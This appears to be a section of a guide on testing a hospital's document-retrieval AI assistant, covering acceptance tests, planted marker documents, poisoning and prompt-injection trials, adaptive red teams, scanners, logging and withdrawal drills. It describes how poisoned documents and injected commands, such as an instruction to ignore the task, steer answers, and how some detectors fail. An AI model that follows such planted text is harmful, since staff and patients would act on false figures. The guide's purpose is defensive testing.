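Hospitals can also buy together. Ten hospitals that each pay $200,000 a year bring an integrator $2 million in annual revenue, and they can share a lawyer's fees and a set of contract terms. However, a flaw in that integrator's system could affect all ten.

If a supplier refuses even the basic duties, the hospital can still limit what it entrusts to that supplier. It can connect only the folder of published policies, keep the originals and approval records on its own systems, leave email and web access switched off, and sign for one year instead of five.

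## Testing the controls before and after delivery

An integrator can install every control in the contract and still configure one incorrectly. Someone might forget the permission label on a folder, or leave a filter in a mode that only logs warnings. To catch such mistakes, the hospital has to test the assistant its staff will use, with the hospital's own documents and user accounts.

Suppliers usually offer three other kinds of evidence first, none of which would reveal the unlabelled folder. Security questionnaire answers describe what the supplier believes about its product. A certificate normally covers a company's procedures, or one version of the software on the day of the audit. A benchmark score measures a language model in somebody else's set-up.

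Test results also transfer poorly from one document store to another. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on several public question sets. On Natural Questions, the black-box PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time, but only 11% of the time after the researchers added more texts containing the correct answers. A hospital that has one manual per pump has few such additional texts, so it gets little of that protection.

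Tests that skip the search can also overstate or understate an attack's success rate. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied hidden text that pushes a product up an AI shopping assistant's recommendations. When the altered product description went straight to the model, as in earlier studies, a fixed command to ignore the task succeeded 43.5% of the time. When the description had to pass through a retriever and reranker first, the command succeeded 14.8% of the time, largely because the added text made the description harder to find. The success rate of another attack, whose text repeated the shopper's query, rose from 49.5% to 53.5%. These figures come from one small model and one shopping collection.

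### An acceptance test for the hospital

The hospital can run this test during the pilot, before it accepts the system. The numbers and pass marks are starting points.

| Group | Questions | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 300 | How long does this pump run on battery? | 95% correct and no dangerous errors |
| No answer in the store | 100 | The same question about a pump whose manual nobody has loaded | The assistant declines at least 95 |
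| Superseded policies | 100 | What must staff check before a transfer? | The old version never reaches the context |
| Permissions | 300 | A porter asks about an invented patient's record | No restricted chunk leaves the store |
| Marked documents | 60 | A question about a planted page | Depends on the route and the type of mark |

Checking 860 answers at two minutes each takes about 29 hours. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, rejects a universal pass mark because a medical tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. The hospital should set its own pass marks before it sees any results.

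The questions with known answers should come from staff, for example from help-desk records, and the people who own each document should write the answers. Some questions should include typing errors and unofficial names for equipment. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a similar test of Singapore Airlines' public search assistant by the testing company Resaro, which used 2,800 questions. About a third were versions of the airline's own questions with changes such as synonyms and misspellings. Resaro scored the final answers first, then measured recall, precision and faithfulness to locate the faults.

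To test whether the assistant declines questions its documents can't answer, the hospital can ask for the pump's running time twice, first with the manual in the store and again after the integrator has hidden it. The assistant should answer the first time and decline the second. If it still answers "four hours", the figure came from the model's parameters, a cached answer or a copy of the manual nobody knew about.

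A good test question for a superseded policy is about something the new version dropped. The chunk from the old version will then match the question better than anything in the current policy, which is the hardest case for the version rules.

Testers should check permissions in the retrieval log, because a model can receive a restricted chunk without mentioning it in its answer. They should also have a consultant ask a question and then a porter ask the same one, to see whether the porter receives the consultant's cached answer. They can then remove a test user from a group and repeat that user's question to see how long the old permission lasts.

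### Documents with a harmless mark

A marked document contains text that testers can recognise if it appears in an answer. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models leak private examples from their context, uses three kinds of mark: a random 64-character code, an obviously false fact, and a string of rare word fragments. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a system that adds random strings to retrieved chunks and, if any appear in the output, treats them as a sign that someone is copying the store's contents.

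The hospital needs a random code to detect word-for-word copying and an invented fact to detect when the model relies on a chunk without repeating its code. If a planted page gives a running time of 7 hours 13 minutes for a pump that doesn't exist, an answer with that figure almost certainly came from the page.

No ward owns the invented pump, so the page about it is safe in the live store. Because no genuine text competes with it, the page can be used to test ingestion, permissions and deletion, but not resistance to poisoning. To test resistance, the integrator should set up a copy of the system that staff can't reach, with the same documents and settings. Testers can then add a page that gives eight hours for a real pump whose manual gives four. To test for injected commands, they can plant an instruction for the assistant to end its answer with an unusual but harmless word.

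Testers should submit marked documents through every route real documents take, such as the shared folder, the supplier portal, approved websites and email. Inserting text directly into the index skips the checks the hospital is paying for. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks work only when documents are short enough to avoid the usual splitting, so testers should include long files as well.

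### Entry, retrieval and effect

For each document they plant in the test copy, testers should record whether it entered the store, whether the system retrieved it into the context, and whether it changed the answer.

| Result | Documents | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 60 | |
| Entered the store | 24 | 40% |
| Reached the context | 18 | 75% |
| Changed the answer | 9 | 50% |

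The overall success rate is 9 out of 60, or 15%, but it depends heavily on the ingestion checks. An attacker with a trusted employee's account might get past those checks every time, which would raise the success rate to 0.75 × 0.50, or 37.5%. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that gave only the 15% figure.

Deciding whether a document changed an answer requires a comparison. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, collect four answers to each question: with and without the planted text, each with the defence on and off. With the planted text present, let P be the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and J the share on which the attacker's answer appears only when the defence is on. The real improvement is

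N = P − J

An adapted version of TrustRAG, tested on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage, removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others, so the net change, N, was zero. But the software counted every response that contained the attacker's answer, including those that rejected it. The researchers read the 40 responses and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions.

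An assistant that tells a nurse "a web page gives eight hours, but the manual gives four" has answered well, but a word search would count the answer as a successful attack because it contains "eight hours". *GuardRAG* (2026), a more recent defence paper, still scores attacks by word search. A language model can judge the answers instead, though its verdicts also need checking. In Dahal and Xiong's audit, the model's verdicts matched people's on 64 of the 69 answers it judged clearly, and it gave no clear verdict on another 26. Because the test uses only 60 planted documents, hospital staff can read every answer themselves.

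They also found that a detector looking for unusual gaps between retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none of the 96 that used five, so testers should try both one and five. Adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA. If a supplier offers such an instruction as an easy safeguard, the hospital should test it before accepting it.

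After a planted document changes an answer, testers should hide it and repeat the question. In one of Dahal and Xiong's tests, planted passages had turned 90 answers false, and 87 reverted when the researchers removed the passages.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the hospital runs 300 permission tests and finds no leak. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

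(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 300 clean tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need roughly 475 tests to show a rate below 1%. After the supplier fixes the fault, the hospital needs to test with a new set of questions, because the fix may work only for the question that failed. It also can't keep repeating the whole test until one round has no failures. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a round of 300 tests, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such rounds.

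The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Ten questions with thirty wordings each are closer to 10 tests than to 300. Dahal and Xiong had the same problem because their questions shared planted passages in groups of ten, so they widened their margins of error. Asking each question several times is still useful because models can answer differently each time, but it doesn't replace asking new questions.

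Even a failure rate just below 1% may be too high, because it allows up to 100 failures a month if users ask 10,000 questions. Showing that fewer than one question in 100,000 leaks a patient's record would take 300,000 tests without a leak. For failures that serious, the hospital has to rely mainly on a check in ordinary program code and use the tests to confirm that the integrator has switched that check on everywhere.

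### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The calculation applies to questions drawn at random from those that staff ask. Testing with such questions estimates the system's average chance of failure, but an attacker looks for the question on which it is most likely to fail.

Suppose a system fails every time on one question in 2,000. A random test of 300 questions has an 86% chance of missing that question. The system would then pass with an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, but an attacker who found the weak question would succeed at every attempt. The attacker also chooses the wording of the planted document, so there are far more possible attacks than questions.

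A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail when attackers adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small model, first with standard attacks and then with software that revised each attack based on the result. Some of the defences that did best against the standard attacks failed up to 50% of the time against the revised ones. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that security evaluations must keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

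The hospital can hire an adaptive red team, a group that attacks the system and learns from each failure, to search for weak points directly. Human testers can find weaknesses that automated tools miss. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of cases, while the human testers together succeeded in all of them. The paper recommends giving testers the details of every defence. The hospital should do this even if the supplier objects, since a former employee of the supplier would also know those details.

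The team should also try each attack more than once. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated attacks on AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

Some of the testing should start from an ordinary employee's account, because a red team that starts from the internet may spend all its time trying to break in and never reach the retriever. Ward and Harguess (2025), in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, note that insiders can skip the reconnaissance and preparation that outsiders need and go straight to planting documents.

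A failed attack doesn't prove that a system is safe either. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but the attempts were related and came from one attacker, and a different attacker might find a gap. Such a filter also suits secrets with a known form, and there is no reason to expect it to stop a false running time.

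The red team should report how long it worked, what it knew and how many attempts each successful attack took. The hospital learns more from "two people with full documentation failed for ten days" than from "no critical findings". It should add any that succeed to the set of attacks it repeats later.

### Public tools and outside testers

Free tools can supply attacks and save time, but most need adapting. The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues covers false answers and refusals, along with seven defences, none of which gave robust protection. Kumar and Sahaym list this benchmark among the evaluations whose planted texts contain the exact target question. *SafeRAG* (2025) mixes genuine passages with four kinds of hostile text: repetitive partial evidence, contradictions, hidden advertising and text that provokes refusals. It doesn't cover the known poisoning methods thoroughly.

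Vulnerability scanners such as garak and PyRIT send large numbers of hostile prompts to a model and score the replies automatically. The *garak* (2024) paper presents the tool as a quick way for security staff without machine-learning experience to try known attacks. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues compared four scanners in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) and checked more than 1,000 replies by hand. In up to 37% of cases, the scanners were wrong about whether an attack had worked. The tools have changed since, and garak had a new release in September 2026. A scan that sends prompts only through the chat box will still miss hostile text in retrieved documents, such as a supplier's manual.

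IMDA's guide comes closer to what a buyer needs because it covers testing whole applications and then their components. It warns that public benchmarks can't cover leaks of an organisation's own data, and treats the attack collections it lists as material to adapt. Its companion tool, Moonshot, gives an overall grade from A to E. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that the user chooses how many prompts to run and that a language model marks some of the tests. Twenty prompts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, so the hospital should ask how many prompts are behind any grade.

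Independent assessments of deployed systems mostly measure accuracy. Resaro's test of the airline's assistant left out hostile inputs, reasoning that the assistant's safeguards already dealt with them. A security test would check that assumption. About two thirds of Resaro's questions were fully synthetic, and the published account explains the method but doesn't give the assistant's scores. Resaro's test is a good model for the first group of questions in the hospital's test, but not for the planted documents.

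Buyers also have little basis for comparing testing firms. Companies in a Singapore pilot asked for common standards and an accreditation scheme, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the foundation's accreditation programme followed in May 2026. Until such schemes mature, a hospital can ask a firm how it would trace a planted document from the supplier portal to an answer. A proposal only to send prompts to the language model is inadequate because it would not test that path.

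### Testing again after a change

The acceptance result applies to the system as it was that week.

| Change | What can go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | It reads the same chunks differently or follows more commands | Known answers, no answer in the store, marked documents |
| Embedding model | Different chunks reach the top k, and old filter thresholds no longer fit | All groups, after the integrator rebuilds the index |
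| Chunking | Rules lose their exceptions, and new chunks lack permission labels | Known answers, permissions, marked documents |
| Sources | New people can write to the store, and new text contradicts the old | Superseded policies, permissions, marked documents through the new route |

Testers should compare results question by question, because the total score can stay the same while different answers are wrong. An assistant may answer 285 of 300 questions correctly both before and after an update, even though the update fixed twelve answers and made twelve others wrong, including one on drug doses.

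Some changes arrive without notice, such as when a cloud company adjusts a service. A nightly run of 30 fixed questions will catch many of them. If a change breaks 5% of answers, the run has about a 79% chance of including at least one broken answer. Resaro recommends continued testing even when nobody has changed the system, because users' questions change. The hospital can add a few recent staff questions to the set each month.

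### Rebuilding an answer from the logs

For each answer, the log should hold:

- the question, the time, the user and the user's groups at that moment
- every search query, including any that the model wrote itself
- the candidate chunks with their scores, including those that just missed the top k
- each filter's decision, with its threshold
- the identifiers, versions and hashes of the chunks in the context, and the full context as assembled
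- the versions and settings of the model, embedding model and reranker
- the answer, its citations and any action the assistant took

To test the log, the hospital can pick 20 answers from the previous month and ask someone outside the integrator's team to rebuild the context for each. The rebuilt context should match the logged context exactly, and a missing chunk is a sign of a faulty log. Testers should look especially at answers based on web pages or on documents that staff have since deleted. The wording of a regenerated answer may differ even if the log is correct, because models vary from run to run.

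### A timed withdrawal drill

The hospital should practise removing a test document before it has to remove a harmful one. Testers add the page about the invented pump two weeks before the exercise, so that it has time to spread into summaries, caches and backups. They ask the assistant about the pump 12 times from different accounts and, if it has a memory, get it to save the figure.

Testers then report the test page as they would a real one. If the contract promises removal at any hour, they send the report at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. They measure the time from sending the report until the page stops appearing in searches, until the last cached answer disappears, and until the integrator has rebuilt every summary that used the page. The contract's four-hour limit applies to hiding the page, and the other steps may take longer.

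Searching for the random code finds exact copies of the text, while asking about the running time can reveal a summary or memory note that repeats the figure in different wording. Neither finds leftover embeddings, so the integrator has to look them up by chunk identifier. Testers should also restore a backup to an isolated machine and ask the question again. A few questions about genuine pumps will show whether the integrator removed too much.

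Finally, the hospital asks the integrator for a list of everyone who received an answer based on the page. The testers know that 12 people did. If the list has only nine names, then in a real incident the hospital would fail to warn a quarter of the staff who had read the wrong figure.
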